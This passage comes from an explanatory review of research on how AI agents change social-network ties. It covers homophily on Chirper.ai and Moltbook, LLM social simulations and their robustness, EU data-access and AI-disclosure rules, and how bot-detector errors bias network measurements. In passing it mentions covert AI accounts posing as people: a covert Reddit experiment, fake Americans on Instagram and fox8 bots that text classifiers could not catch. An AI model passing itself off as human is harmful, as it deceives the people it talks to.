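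Hashemi and Macy describe this as a comparison with random pairs, but they drew the other agents only from outside the community, and truly random pairs would include some from inside. For a community with 30% of the agents, 1.22 times the outside figure is about 1.14 times the figure for everyone. Neither ratio shows whether similar agents followed each other or became similar afterwards.

To separate selection from influence, Hashemi and Macy looked at agents at the moment one followed the other, and found that agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents. Connected agents then grew more alike over the following year, including agents whose owners had given them no description. This fits influence, but all Chirpers could have been drifting towards a common style. In the same study, the posts became easier for a commercial detector to recognise as AI-written over time, which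 could be a sign of such a drift. Comparing connected agents with agents who never followed each other would help to tell influence from drift.

Political sorting was far weaker than in the choice experiments. Among 1,988 Chirpers with a clear leaning, assortativity was 0.13, compared with 0.58 in a human network. The agents saw only posts, with no party labels, which may explain much of the contrast with GPT-4o mini's near-complete separation. The comparison with people is less reliable because only 310 of the 1,988 leaned conservative, and the ordinary assortativity coefficient understates a preference when one group is small.

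### Selection, then influence?

*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) tracked about 20,000 Chirpers over 52 weeks. Each week, GPT-4o mini rated the language of each agent's posts from 0 (most masculine) to 100 (most feminine). Individual agents' scores often moved back and forth, but in every week, agents who followed each other had more similar scores than expected by chance under two kinds of null model.

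Fadaei and colleagues then estimated selection and influence separately. For selection, they used a model related to the temporal exponential random graph model to see which new follows appeared. For influence, they tested whether an agent's score moved towards the scores of the agents it followed.

| Weeks | New follows | Movement towards followed agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Favoured similar agents | Little or none |
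| 9–16 | No clear preference | No clear effect |
| 17–32 | Slightly favoured different agents | No clear effect |
| 33–48 | Moved back towards similar agents | Clear |
| 49–52 | Favoured similar agents | Uncertain |

In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation between two agents' scores cut the odds of a new follow by 17.5%. Fadaei and colleagues suggest that agents first choose others similar to themselves and later become more like them, as some studies have found among people.

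A change of language models may also explain why the preference for similar agents vanished. Chirper.ai changed its underlying models around July 2023, which falls in roughly weeks 9 to 14, when the preference vanished. The new models may have had different preferences from the old ones. Fadaei and colleagues list the change as a limitation. Their study has no comparison group because it covers a single platform that switched all its agents at about the same time.

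The selection model accounts for the overall number of follows and for agents who follow back, but leaves out triadic closure, and this omission can exaggerate a preference for similar agents. Agents could also appear to sort by gender when they are sorting by topic, for example if those that post about football follow each other and GPT-4o mini rates football posts as masculine.

The data also can't show when agents unfollow each other, because the weekly networks are cumulative. Once a follow appears, it stays in every later network.

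### Who replies to whom on Moltbook

Research on Moltbook records replies instead of follows, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from Chirper.ai.

| Study | Platform | Period | Members analysed | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and Macy | Chirper.ai | April 2023 to May 2024 | 32,000 | Follow |
| Fadaei and colleagues | Chirper.ai | May 2023 to April 2024 | About 20,000 | Follow, kept permanently |
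| Hou and Ji | Moltbook | Everything available on 2 February 2026 | 17,417 | Reply or comment |

Hou and Ji found 161,320 directed ties. They recorded a tie from an agent to the author of each post or comment it replied to. This definition helps to explain why so few ties were mutual. An author whose post draws 200 comments gains up to 200 incoming ties, and would have to reply to every commenter to make them all mutual. On Chirper.ai, where a tie is a follow, 42.8% of ties were mutual, which is similar to Twitter. The gap between the platforms may therefore come mostly from counting follows on one and comments on the other. Hou and Ji also compared their network with human networks as varied as an online game and Wikipedia, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI either.

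The top tenth of agents on Moltbook received nearly half of all incoming ties. This is about what preferential attachment would produce, although Hou and Ji call it extreme. In the textbook model, if every newcomer sends out nine ties, close to Moltbook's average, the top tenth receive about 55% of incoming ties. Moltbook's agents may have favored popular agents no more strongly than newcomers in that model do, and less strongly than the language models in the choice experiments did.

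Two of Hou and Ji's results seem to contradict each other. Clustering measures how often two agents tied to the same agent are also tied to each other, and it was higher on Moltbook than in shuffled networks where each agent kept the same number of ties. But when Hou and Ji counted trios of agents directly, triangles were rarer than in the shuffled networks, as was nearly every other kind of trio with at least one tie. Trios with no ties were more common.

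Hou and Ji take this to mean that Moltbook has tight local groups inside a loosely connected whole. They ignored the direction of ties when measuring clustering but not when counting trios. That can't fully explain the difference between the two results, because three agents who form a triangle still form one when the ties have directions. Direction only determines which of seven kinds it is.

Sampling is a likelier explanation. Hou and Ji measured clustering on the whole network, but to save computing time they counted trios among only 5,000 randomly chosen agents. In a sample of that size, each tie belongs to 4,998 trios, one for every possible third member. If the real and shuffled samples had equal numbers of ties, a shortage of some kinds of trio that contain ties would require a surplus of others. Hou and Ji found "nearly all" kinds that contain ties in short supply. The few exceptions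 could make up the difference, but a simpler explanation is that the real sample had fewer ties than the shuffled ones.

That could easily happen. A random sample of 5,000 agents includes 29% of the members, but on average only about 8% of the ties, or 13,300, connect two sampled agents. The exact number depends heavily on which hubs are in the sample. The clustering result is more reliable than the trio count until somebody counts trios in the whole network, or repeats the count on many samples and shuffles each one separately.

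### How much do the owners decide?

Hou and Ji caution that some of the patterns on Moltbook may reflect the choices of the agents' owners, who design the agents and write their instructions. If two owners each create an agent that loves anime and the agents follow each other, the agents' similarity comes from their owners. An owner could also make an agent a hub by telling it to comment on as many posts as possible.

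The 4,805 Chirpers without a description also grew more similar to the agents they were connected to, so descriptions can't account for all of the increase in similarity. But Hashemi and Macy report this result for change over time, and it doesn't show why similar agents followed each other in the first place.

Platform design may matter as much as the owners do. A Chirper can search for posts by keyword or look up what is trending. A search for cats will mostly return posts by agents that write about cats, so an agent that writes about cats and searches for them would meet many similar agents even if it had no preference for them. Trending lists also give popular agents more exposure. A platform could test the effect of these features by randomly assigning half of its agents to see posts chosen without regard to topic or popularity. If those agents still followed similar agents at the same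 rate as the other half, the preference would come from the model or its instructions.

### From agents' ties to people's

None of these platforms can show an effect on ties between people. Chirper.ai has only AI members, so removing them leaves an empty human-only graph. Moltbook may be different. Hou and Ji describe it as a place that agents and people share, but the sentiment study mentioned earlier calls it agent-only.

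The platforms are more useful for predicting composition effects. Suppose a network of people has 100,000 follows and a political assortativity of 0.58, the human figure above. Agents then join, with 50,000 follows among themselves and an assortativity of 0.13, as on Chirper.ai. If both populations are evenly split between left and right, assortativity in the full network falls to 0.43. The network would look much less divided, even though no person had followed or unfollowed anyone.

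The choice experiments are more relevant to assistants that select contacts for people. But Papachristou and Yuan point out that people form close groups partly because they have limited time for others, a limit that language models don't share. In one check, they also required the chosen agent to confirm each tie, and the agent always did, whereas people turn down invitations, forget to reply and stop calling. An assistant that prefers popular people might therefore make many introductions to the same busy person that lead to very few friendships.

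A large employer could test whether showing an assistant how many contacts people already have affects how unequally ties are spread. The assistant would suggest lunch partners to new staff, with the contact counts hidden from it in randomly chosen offices. A year later, researchers would ask everyone whom they still have lunch with and compare the inequality of those ties between the two sets of offices.

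## Can simulations predict the effect on a human network?

A trial of an assistant that suggests lunch partners to new staff would take an employer at least a year. A simulation of the same trial can run overnight without putting any real friendships at risk. Most simulations of this kind are agent-based, which means that a computer keeps track of many separate agents and the network grows out of what each of them does. A typical one works like this:

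1. The program shows each agent some posts or messages, usually from agents it has ties to.
2. The agent posts, replies, reposts or does nothing.
3. The agent keeps its ties or changes some of them.
4. The program returns to step 1. After a fixed number of rounds, the researcher measures the network.

Many simulations leave out step 3. They can show how an opinion spreads through a network, but not whether anybody loses a friend.

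### What the language model stands for

Researchers used to write a rule for everything a simulated agent did, but now they can use a language model to generate its actions. In most studies, the model plays a person. The prompt describes, say, a 45-year-old nurse with conservative views, and the model generates her posts. The simulated network then contains no AI participants, so its full graph and its human-only graph are identical. Researchers can use such a simulation to test a change to a platform's feed, but not the effect of AI accounts joining the network.

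To study AI accounts, researchers can let a language model act as itself among simulated people, then run the simulation again without it. They can also represent both the people and the AI with equations instead of language models.

Larooij and Törnberg's *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) is a well-known example of using language models to simulate people. Agents with political profiles could post, repost and follow each other, so the network could change. The network split along party lines, a few accounts received most of the attention, and more partisan agents had more influence. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes to the platform, including a chronological feed, more posts from the other party, and hidden follower counts. None solved these problems, and some improved one but worsened another. The chronological feed, for instance, spread attention more evenly but gave extreme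 posts more reach.

They suspect the cause is a loop in which agents repost partisan material and the reposts gain its authors new followers. To test this, a platform could choose communities at random, hide reposts there from accounts that users don't follow, and check whether the follow network becomes less divided.

In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (2025), Piao, Lu and colleagues let thousands of agents form their own network. The agents clustered with others like themselves and their opinions polarised. When *Nature Communications* published the work in October 2026, its title no longer included "human-like". Whether the polarisation resembles human behaviour matters when using the result to forecast what people will do, but not when treating it as a finding about AI agents, like those on Chirper.ai.

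### A rule that guarantees echo chambers

Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, mixed two types of agent in one network. Their starting opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, came from 5,199 Reddit comments about gun control and abortion. One type updated its opinion with a formula:

new opinion = (average of neighbours' opinions + ρ × own original opinion) / (1 + ρ)

If ρ, the agent's stubbornness, is 1, an agent that started at 0.6 and has neighbours averaging 0.2 moves to 0.4. The other type of agent was a language model that read its neighbours' messages and wrote its own, which a separate program converted into a number.

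Jiang and colleagues tried nine mixes of agents, from all formula-based to all language models. After every round, each agent connected to the five others whose stated opinions were closest to its own original opinion. Echo chambers formed in every mix, and the researchers attribute this to the rewiring rule.

They are surely right, because the rule hardly needs any help from the agents. Imagine 100 agents with evenly spaced opinions who never speak or change their minds. Connecting each of them to its five nearest neighbours already puts 98% of ties between agents on the same side of zero. So these echo chambers don't show that AI participants sort people, and the language models never chose a tie. (In the link-choice experiments they did, and often preferred candidates like themselves.)

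The more informative result is that opinions ended up less polarised in populations of language models than in populations of formulas, largely because the agents gave up their original positions. Jiang and colleagues define a cost that rises when agents move away from their original positions or disagree with their neighbours. The ratio of this cost to the lowest possible on the same network was about five times as high for language models as for formulas. If people behaved like the language models, a survey of stated opinions would show growing agreement while most ties still joined people who had started out on the same side.

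### Do AI agents make trends spread further?

Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, placed AI agents among simulated people. They began with two existing surveys, each answered by about 280 people. In one, people chose one of three messaging apps or none, knowing each app's features and what share of their friends used it. In the other, they chose between energy policies. The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now very old models, the same questions along with each person's demographic details.

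The answers give each respondent an adoption threshold, which is the share of friends who must have adopted something before the respondent will. In simplified form,

threshold = (appeal of adopting nothing − appeal of the features) / value of each percentage point of friends

If the difference in appeal is 20 and each percentage point of friends is worth 0.5, the threshold is 40%. If each point is worth 1, the threshold falls to 20%. Friends' views carried much more weight for the models than for people, so the models' thresholds were lower. In the energy survey, friends' views accounted for 51% of the importance of all attributes for GPT-3.5 and 32% for Gemini, but only 13% for people.

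Hitz and colleagues then simulated how apps and policies would spread through 18 real networks, starting from 1% of members. When GPT-3.5 agents held a random 20% of the positions, 2.22 times as many members switched to a new messaging app as in a network of only people. Support for an energy policy was 1.14 times as high.

These ratios count the AI agents' own adoptions, so part of each increase is a composition effect. Suppose 10% of members adopt an app when all of them are people. If AI agents replace 20% of the members and 71% of the agents adopt the app, while people's behaviour doesn't change, adoption across the whole network is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 71%, or 22.2%. This is the full 2.22-fold increase, with no rise in the adoption rate among people. Some simulated people presumably did adopt because their AI neighbours had, but only the adoption rate among people would show how many.

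The networks were also fixed, so nobody could unfollow an AI agent that kept adopting new apps, and the simulation doesn't show whether friends who ended up on different apps stayed in touch.

### An AI that learns from a majority and a minority

The equations in Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, describe people who are trying to estimate some unknown quantity. Each person starts with an independent and equally good guess. After that:

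1. The AI publishes a weighted average of everyone's original guesses.
2. Each person updates: new belief = (1 − β) × average belief of the people they listen to + β × the AI's output. Here β is how much they rely on the AI.
3. The AI updates: new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's current beliefs. (This ρ is unrelated to stubbornness. A high value means the AI updates slowly.)
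4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until everyone agrees.

The population consists of a majority and a minority, and people are more likely to listen to their own group. Because all the original guesses are equally good, each group's guesses should count in proportion to its size. But majority members have more listeners, so their guesses count for too much even without an AI.

The table shows the majority's share of influence over the final belief, calculated with the paper's formulas. The majority is twice the size of the minority, and ties are five times as likely within a group as between groups. A fast AI replaces 90% of its output each round, and a slow one replaces 10%.

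| Situation | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Representative training data, everyone relies on the AI for 20% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| Representative data, majority relies on it for 10%, minority for 50% | 76.8% | 71.0% |
| 90% of training weight on the majority, everyone relies on it for 20% | 81.3% | 86.5% |

The ideal is 66.7%, compared with 75.9% without AI. Both AIs help when the data is representative and the majority and minority rely on the AI equally. If the minority relies on it much more than the majority does, the fast AI is slightly worse than no AI, but the slow one still helps.

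This is an instance of the paper's main theorem. If the AI updates faster than some threshold, practically no single choice of training weights improves on having no AI throughout the range of segregation and reliance that the theorem covers. Its conditions are demanding, though. For a majority twice the size of the minority, that range has to include networks where ties within groups are more than 40 times as likely as ties between them. Acemoglu and colleagues say these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

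The last row shows why slow updating isn't always good. A slow AI mostly keeps repeating its first summary, which it made before people had influenced each other. This helps if that summary was representative and hurts if it wasn't. Giving the minority extra weight can also do harm. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when everyone relies on the AI equally and only a little, extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation and hurts at low and high ones.

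They also prove that separate AIs for separate topics always do better than no AI, and that replacing them with a single general AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. In this version, the specialists have an advantage from the start because each learns only from the group with first-hand information, and the other group starts with a belief of zero.

The model assumes that people always listen to the same people, which is an important limit for studying ties. If Ana gives the AI 20% of her attention, her attention to each of her contacts falls by a fifth, so she can never drop Ben and keep Chloe. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a changing network as future work and warn that it is hard to add to this kind of model.

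### Errors that circulate between people and AI

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, track errors instead of beliefs. People pick up errors from each other and from an AI, and the AI picks them up from people when it retrains:

people's next error = (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α × people's current error + μ × (1 − κ) × AI's current error]

AI's next error = γ × AI's current error + (1 − γ) × people's average error

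In the first equation, μ is the share of information that people get from the AI, α is how much errors grow as people share them, δ is the share of errors that people catch or forget, and κ is the share of the AI's errors that a regulator filters out. In the second, γ is the share of old data in the AI's training. Errors eventually fade if

(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α + μ × (1 − κ)] < 1

This condition suggests that AI can stabilise what society knows, whereas Bos and Bosi warn that retraining can destabilise it. With an α of 1.5, a δ of 0.2 and no filtering, the left side is 1.2 without AI, so errors grow. If people get 60% of their information from the AI, it is 0.96, so errors fade. This is because people in this model amplify errors as they pass them on, while the AI doesn't. If errors would fade without the AI, adding it can slow their decline but never make them grow, however little the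 regulator filters. A model in which the AI also amplified errors, or added new ones at each retraining, might support the warning better.

Homophily makes differences between groups last longer, but it doesn't affect whether errors eventually fade. In an example with two groups of equal size, α is 1.2, δ is 0.2 and 30% of information comes from the AI. If people give 60% of their attention to their own group, 13% of any difference between the groups' errors remains after each round. If they give 90%, 54% remains. The average error is the same in both cases, and because the AI learns only from the average, homophily doesn't make the AI any worse when the groups are the same size.

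This model also fixes who pays attention to whom, so it can show how homophily affects errors but not how an AI changes homophily.

| Study | What represents the AI | What represents people | Could ties change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larooij and Törnberg | Nothing | Language models | Yes, agents chose whom to follow |
| Piao and colleagues | Language models | The same language models, if anything | Yes, agents formed the network |
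| Jiang and colleagues | Language models | Formulas | Yes, by a fixed rule |
| Hitz and colleagues | Thresholds from language models | Thresholds from a survey | No |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | An equation | Equations | No |
| Bos and Bosi | An equation | Equations | No |

Jiang and colleagues' language models could also represent people, since the models' opinions come from Reddit users. Forecasting the effect on human ties would require a simulation with both AI participants and simulated people who decide for themselves which ties to keep, and none of the six has both.

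### Changing the settings

Even a simulation with the right components depends on dozens of small decisions, such as how many posts an agent sees and how many it remembers. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, varied several of these decisions in a simulated 15-round argument about AI regulation among 100 agents with fixed opinions and a fixed follow network. They measured ties as replies and reposts between agents, which could change even though the follows couldn't.

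With GPT-5.2, the results depended heavily on the starting network. Across three starting networks with modestly increasing homophily, the assortativity of the interactions was 0.142, 0.247 and 0.287, and the share of interactions within the same group rose from 46% to about 54%. The researchers point out that this sensitivity isn't a flaw, because people in a more divided network would presumably also interact more with their own side.

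They also varied which side's agents held the best-connected positions. Interactions within the same group made up 69% of the total when the best-connected agents opposed regulation and 76% when they supported it, but assortativity didn't change significantly. The share isn't corrected for chance, so an auditor who reported only that figure could mistake a change in popularity for a change in preference.

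Doubling the number of posts in the feed from five to ten raised assortativity by 0.030. Changing how often agents were active, or how much they remembered, had no significant effect.

The team's October paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar simulation with four models. The table shows how far each change moved assortativity, ignoring direction. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

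| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent descriptions in prose instead of bullet points | 0.194* | 0.002 | 0.035* | 0.023 |
| How often agents are active | 0.068* | 0.103* | 0.108* | 0.107* |
| How much they remember | 0.009 | 0.063* | 0.080* | 0.092* |
| Number of posts in the feed | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.015* | 0.008 |

In the October paper, activity mattered for GPT-5.2 and feed size didn't, the reverse of the same team's earlier result with the same model. The paper corrects for multiple comparisons, which could explain why a weak result lost its statistical significance, but not why the estimated effect of feed size fell from 0.030 to 0.001.

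The most worrying result is in the first row. Rewriting the same descriptions as prose moved assortativity by 0.194, more than the whole range of starting networks moved it in the earlier paper. Agents chose the same kind of action 99.7% of the time but the same target only 55% of the time, so a researcher who checked only whether agents still posted and replied as before would have missed the problem. Running each version more often wouldn't help, because that reduces random error but not the difference between the two formats.

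In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues rebuilt the echo-chamber simulation from Chenxi Wang and colleagues' *Decoding Echo Chambers* (2025). In one of its networks, polarisation rose by 0.590, compared with 0.584 in the original. The echo chamber also appeared on a more Twitter-like platform, where the correlation between neighbours' opinions was 0.41. That correlation fell to 0.19 with a simpler memory, and to −0.11 when the small model Qwen3.5-4B replaced GPT-4o mini. An independent team could therefore reproduce the finding, but it partly depended on the choice of model and memory.

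### Comparing simulated people with real ones

A simulation could pass every robustness check and still be wrong about people. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with 341 participants in an earlier experiment. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 4, saw other people's ratings, could revise their own, and then chose whom to follow. The models received each participant's demographic details and personality scores and went through the same stages.

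For 10 of the 12 models, the spread of first ratings differed significantly from people's, and the highest correlation between a model's ratings and those of the people it imitated was 0.31. Eleven of the models were also more easily swayed than the real participants, with changes of opinion that followed other people's ratings more closely, though for three of them the difference could be due to chance.

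The comparison of follow choices is the most relevant to ties, and the results are mixed. Models tended to pick people with ratings similar to those of the people the real participants had picked. But Proma and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce homophily poorly, because seven of the nine models they could test at this stage picked people whose opinions were, on average, further from their own.

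The models' wrong starting opinions may explain much of this. Suppose the candidates' ratings are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and everyone must follow two. A person at 2 can follow the 2 and the 3, whose average is half a point away. Even a model that strongly prefers similar people, if it started at 0, can get no closer than the 1 and the 2, whose average is 1.5 points away. Llama 3 8B and 70B, the only two models whose distances weren't larger than people's, were also the only two whose starting opinions didn't differ significantly from people's. A fairer test would give each model the real participant's first rating and then ask it whom to follow.

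All 12 models were open and ran on the university's own machines, and the descriptions had little detail. Larger models with more detailed descriptions might do better. But among these 12, larger models weren't reliably closer to people, so size alone may not fix the problem.

### Can simulations at least rank designs?

Defenders of simulation can reasonably reply that it would be useful to learn that one design divides people more than another, or that reposts drive the division, even without knowing that an assistant will lower assortativity by exactly 0.05. Errors that affect both designs equally would cancel out. Ye and colleagues accept part of this argument and ask for stronger checks as the claims get bolder. They call for modest checks on a simulation that only suggests hypotheses, more on one that explains a mechanism, and the most on one that guides policy. They also note that every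 other method has sensitivities of its own.

Simulations can also get rankings wrong. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) reports that people cooperate more in fixed networks than when everyone mixes with everyone, while language models tend to do the opposite. A planner who had used those models to choose between the two arrangements would have picked the one in which people cooperate less.

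Rankings can also depend on a technical limit. Sarangi and colleagues tested whether a recommendation algorithm made agents more active than a chronological feed. With at most 12 actions per round, there was no meaningful difference, because agents nearly always hit the limit. With a limit of 20, agents took 16.9 actions per round with the algorithm and 15.6 with the chronological feed. Both figures are implausibly high for a feed of ten posts, and when the researchers asked the agents to behave more realistically, the difference shrank or disappeared.

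The number of simulated agents also matters. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction among language models can strengthen or even reverse individual models' preferences, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to group size. A ranking from a simulation of 100 agents may therefore not hold for 100,000.

To find out how far to trust rankings, researchers could test them against experiments on people:

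1. Choose a field experiment that compares several designs and measures ties, but has no published results yet.
2. Simulate every design with several models and a range of reasonable settings.
3. Publish the predicted ranking before the results come out.
4. Compare it with the real ranking, and with the predictions of a simple rule-based model and of people who know the platform.
5. Repeat this for many experiments.

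The results have to be unpublished because a language model's training data may describe older experiments. Shirado and Christakis's cooperation game, for example, gave a clear ranking of three bot rules and a condition without bots, but a model that predicted this ranking might be reproducing it from the paper. One correct ranking is also weak evidence, since a random guess will sometimes put three or four designs in the right order.

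A simulation that predicts well for one kind of network might not do so for another, because it includes only the mechanisms somebody built into it. For example, agents that only read and write posts have no equivalent of the tea shop in the microfinance villages. A simulated office could be used to rank ten AI assistants by how well they introduce colleagues, without showing that all ten lead people to stop meeting in the kitchen.

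For now, the safest use of a simulation is to decide which of those ten assistants to try on real staff first. A wrong ranking would then waste a trial, whereas a company that used the same ranking to decide what to release might not find out about the kitchen until every office had the assistant.

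## Can outsiders see the network and tell which accounts are AI?

To check a simulated forecast against a real platform, a researcher has to know which accounts were connected and when each connection began and ended. The records should also start well before AI agents joined the platform and show which accounts are AI.

It is easy to overlook the dates when follows ended. Suppose 1,000 follows existed in January and people have since cancelled 300 of them. A researcher who downloads today's follows with their start dates will find only 700 of those that existed in January. A history rebuilt from this data can only show the network growing, so it would miss every tie that an AI had helped to end.

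### What the platforms release

X ended free access to its research API, which lets programs request data, in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X now charges heavily for its API (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don’t succeed*). Its follower lists carry no dates, so even a paying researcher has to download the same lists repeatedly and compare them to estimate when each follow began. Outsiders can't see most Facebook friendships, even if they pay. Reddit threads show who replied to whom and when, but replies are almost the only ties visible there.

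Bluesky and Mastodon are more open by design. Bluesky publishes each follow as a dated public record, and anyone who records the live stream can also see when a follow is removed. Mastodon runs on thousands of independent servers and lets people hide their follower and following lists, so complete networks are harder to assemble. Both platforms let operators label their accounts as automated, but covert operators have no reason to do so. Another drawback is that the best-known public assistants, such as Grok on X and Meta AI on Threads, operate on other platforms.

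Even the companies' own logs wouldn't be enough to measure how private assistants affect social networks. If Ana asks ChatGPT for a recipe, OpenAI can see the request, but not that she used to phone her aunt for recipes.

### Asking under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers request data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, and Article 40(4) covers internal data, which only "vetted" researchers can use. They apply to a national regulator through a central portal, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator. It decides most cases because most of the big platforms have their European base in Ireland.

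Applicants for internal data must belong to a research institution, study a "systemic risk" to the EU and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Commission (2025). These risks include harm to elections and to users' well-being, so a researcher who studies lost friendships would probably have to argue that losing them harms well-being. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) lists further conditions from a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. For example, the data must not be available in any other way, and a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each.

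On 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, Goanta and Iamnitchi's team requested TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The rejection arrived on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, and the request had failed five of the seven criteria. The team had failed to prove that its members qualified as researchers because it sent documents in a language that the deciding authority didn't officially use. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise others to treat a request as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers from the start.

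Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The announcement describes them as under assessment, although at least one request had failed in February. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher had obtained access yet. In mid-September, Bruns reported from Weller's talk that regulators still hadn't approved any requests.

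The route for public data works better, but how well depends on the platform. X rejects about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three-quarters, according to another post on Snurblog, Bruns's blog. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the Commission found X in breach of Article 40(12) for restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews, tight quotas and blocking researchers from collecting data directly from web pages (scraping). The Commission also fined X, and Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* explains that the decision treats access charges as unlawful when they restrict research on public data. If X complies, more researchers will get its public posts and replies, but the data won't include a label for every AI account.

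Researchers' right to request data will soon extend to an assistant that works in private chats. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that the three services had passed the threshold of 45 million users. They have until January 2027 to meet the extra duties for very large services. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, and researchers may have to argue over how much of a personal conversation that classification covers. Companion apps with fewer users are not covered, even if those users are strongly attached to them.

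Companies constantly test new features on random samples of users, and the results, which researchers have asked to access, may be more valuable than network data. If a platform introduced its assistant to some regions before others, its records could also provide a comparison group and a history from before the launch. But applicants have to guess that such records exist, because the data catalogues that the DSA requires are highly superficial, according to Bruns's account of the talk.

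### What the AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of another EU law, the AI Act, has required many AI participants to disclose that they are AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that the article covers bots on social networks, AI companions and agents that deal with people. An agent should also name the person it is acting for. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

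This is of limited use to a network researcher because the duty is to inform the person who interacts with the AI. The provider can choose the format, and one clear notice before the first exchange is usually enough. Ana may learn in a private chat that she is talking to an AI, while a researcher who downloads the follow network finds no label on the account.

Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and offer a way to detect them. For systems already on the market before August, this duty began on 2 December 2026. The marks could eventually help researchers find AI-written posts, but the European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve them. They also identify text rather than accounts, so someone who pastes in a paragraph from ChatGPT could look the same as a bot.

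Under the rules, a person who properly reviews an AI's draft before sending it doesn't have to disclose the AI's help in a conversation. The law also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so it wouldn't necessarily stop another covert experiment like the one on Reddit. And the people behind the fake Americans on Instagram are unlikely to start labelling them.

### What a detector's mistakes do

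Without labels, researchers have to guess which accounts are AI, usually with a detector. Suppose a network has 10,000 accounts, of which 500 are AI, and the detector catches 90% of the AI accounts but wrongly flags 5% of the human accounts.

| | Flagged and removed | Left in the supposed human-only graph |
|---|---|---|
| AI accounts | 450 | 50 |
| People | 475 | 9,025 |

The detector flags 925 accounts, and more than half of them belong to people. Removing all 925 leaves a graph in which only about 0.6% of accounts are AI, but it also removes many ties between people. A tie between two people survives only if the detector clears both of them. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of people at random, the chance that it clears both is 0.95², or about 90%, so about 10% of the ties between people are lost.

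The damage is worse if the detector wrongly flags the most active people, which it may well do, because posting at all hours makes an account look more automated. Suppose people have ten ties to other people on average, but the 475 wrongly flagged people have 40 each. They then hold a fifth of all tie ends. If people form ties without regard to who will be flagged, only 0.8², or 64%, of human ties survive. The same 5% error rate therefore removes 36% of the ties, and the average among the remaining people falls from ten to 6.7.

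Wrongly flagging human brokers as AI can make a connected network appear fragmented. In the office before the assistant arrived, wrongly flagging Ines and Petra would remove both ties between the teams and leave two groups of three people with no path between them. Missing an AI hub can hide a real split. In the larger network, the 50 AI accounts left in the supposedly human-only graph could connect groups of people who have no path between them without AI.

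Even if researchers use the same detector before and after an AI arrives, the comparison will be distorted if the detector's error rate changes. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of people as AI at first, and then 5% once people start polishing their posts with chatbots. The number of ties between people will appear to fall by about 6%, even if it hasn't changed.

Detection results for one kind of bot are a poor guide to another. Yang and Menczer found in 2023 that coordination revealed the fox8 accounts as bots, but the best available classifiers of AI-written text couldn't tell them from people. On Chirper.ai, a commercial detector recognised agents' posts more easily over time, but those agents weren't hiding. Neither result gives an error rate for a covert agent of late 2026.

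A detector that flags accounts because they follow and repost each other selects them by the same connections the study is trying to measure. Removing those accounts will tend to make the remaining network look less clustered, whether they were bots or activists who had agreed to post together.

### Accounts that are partly human

A yes-or-no label fails when a person and an agent share an account. Suppose Ana's account sends ten messages each to Ben, Chloe and Dan. Her agent writes nine of the messages to Ben and five of the messages to Dan, and Ana writes the rest, including all ten to Chloe. The agent has written 14 of the 30 messages. If the researcher labels an account AI when an agent writes more than half of its messages, Ana counts as human and keeps all three ties. If the agent had written two more messages, she would count as AI and lose all three, including her friendship with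 Chloe.

Labeling messages makes more sense than labeling accounts. The researcher can then record that Ana herself sent ten messages to Chloe, five to Dan and one to Ben, and try several thresholds for what counts as a human tie. Outsiders would need the platform's help, since only the platform or the agent's provider is likely to know whether Ana or her agent sent a message. Some messages would still be hard to classify. If Ana reads and approves every draft, she has sent the messages, though perhaps without thinking much about Ben. And if Ben also has an agent, the two agents could exchange many messages that neither friend reads.

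### Missing people and missing ties

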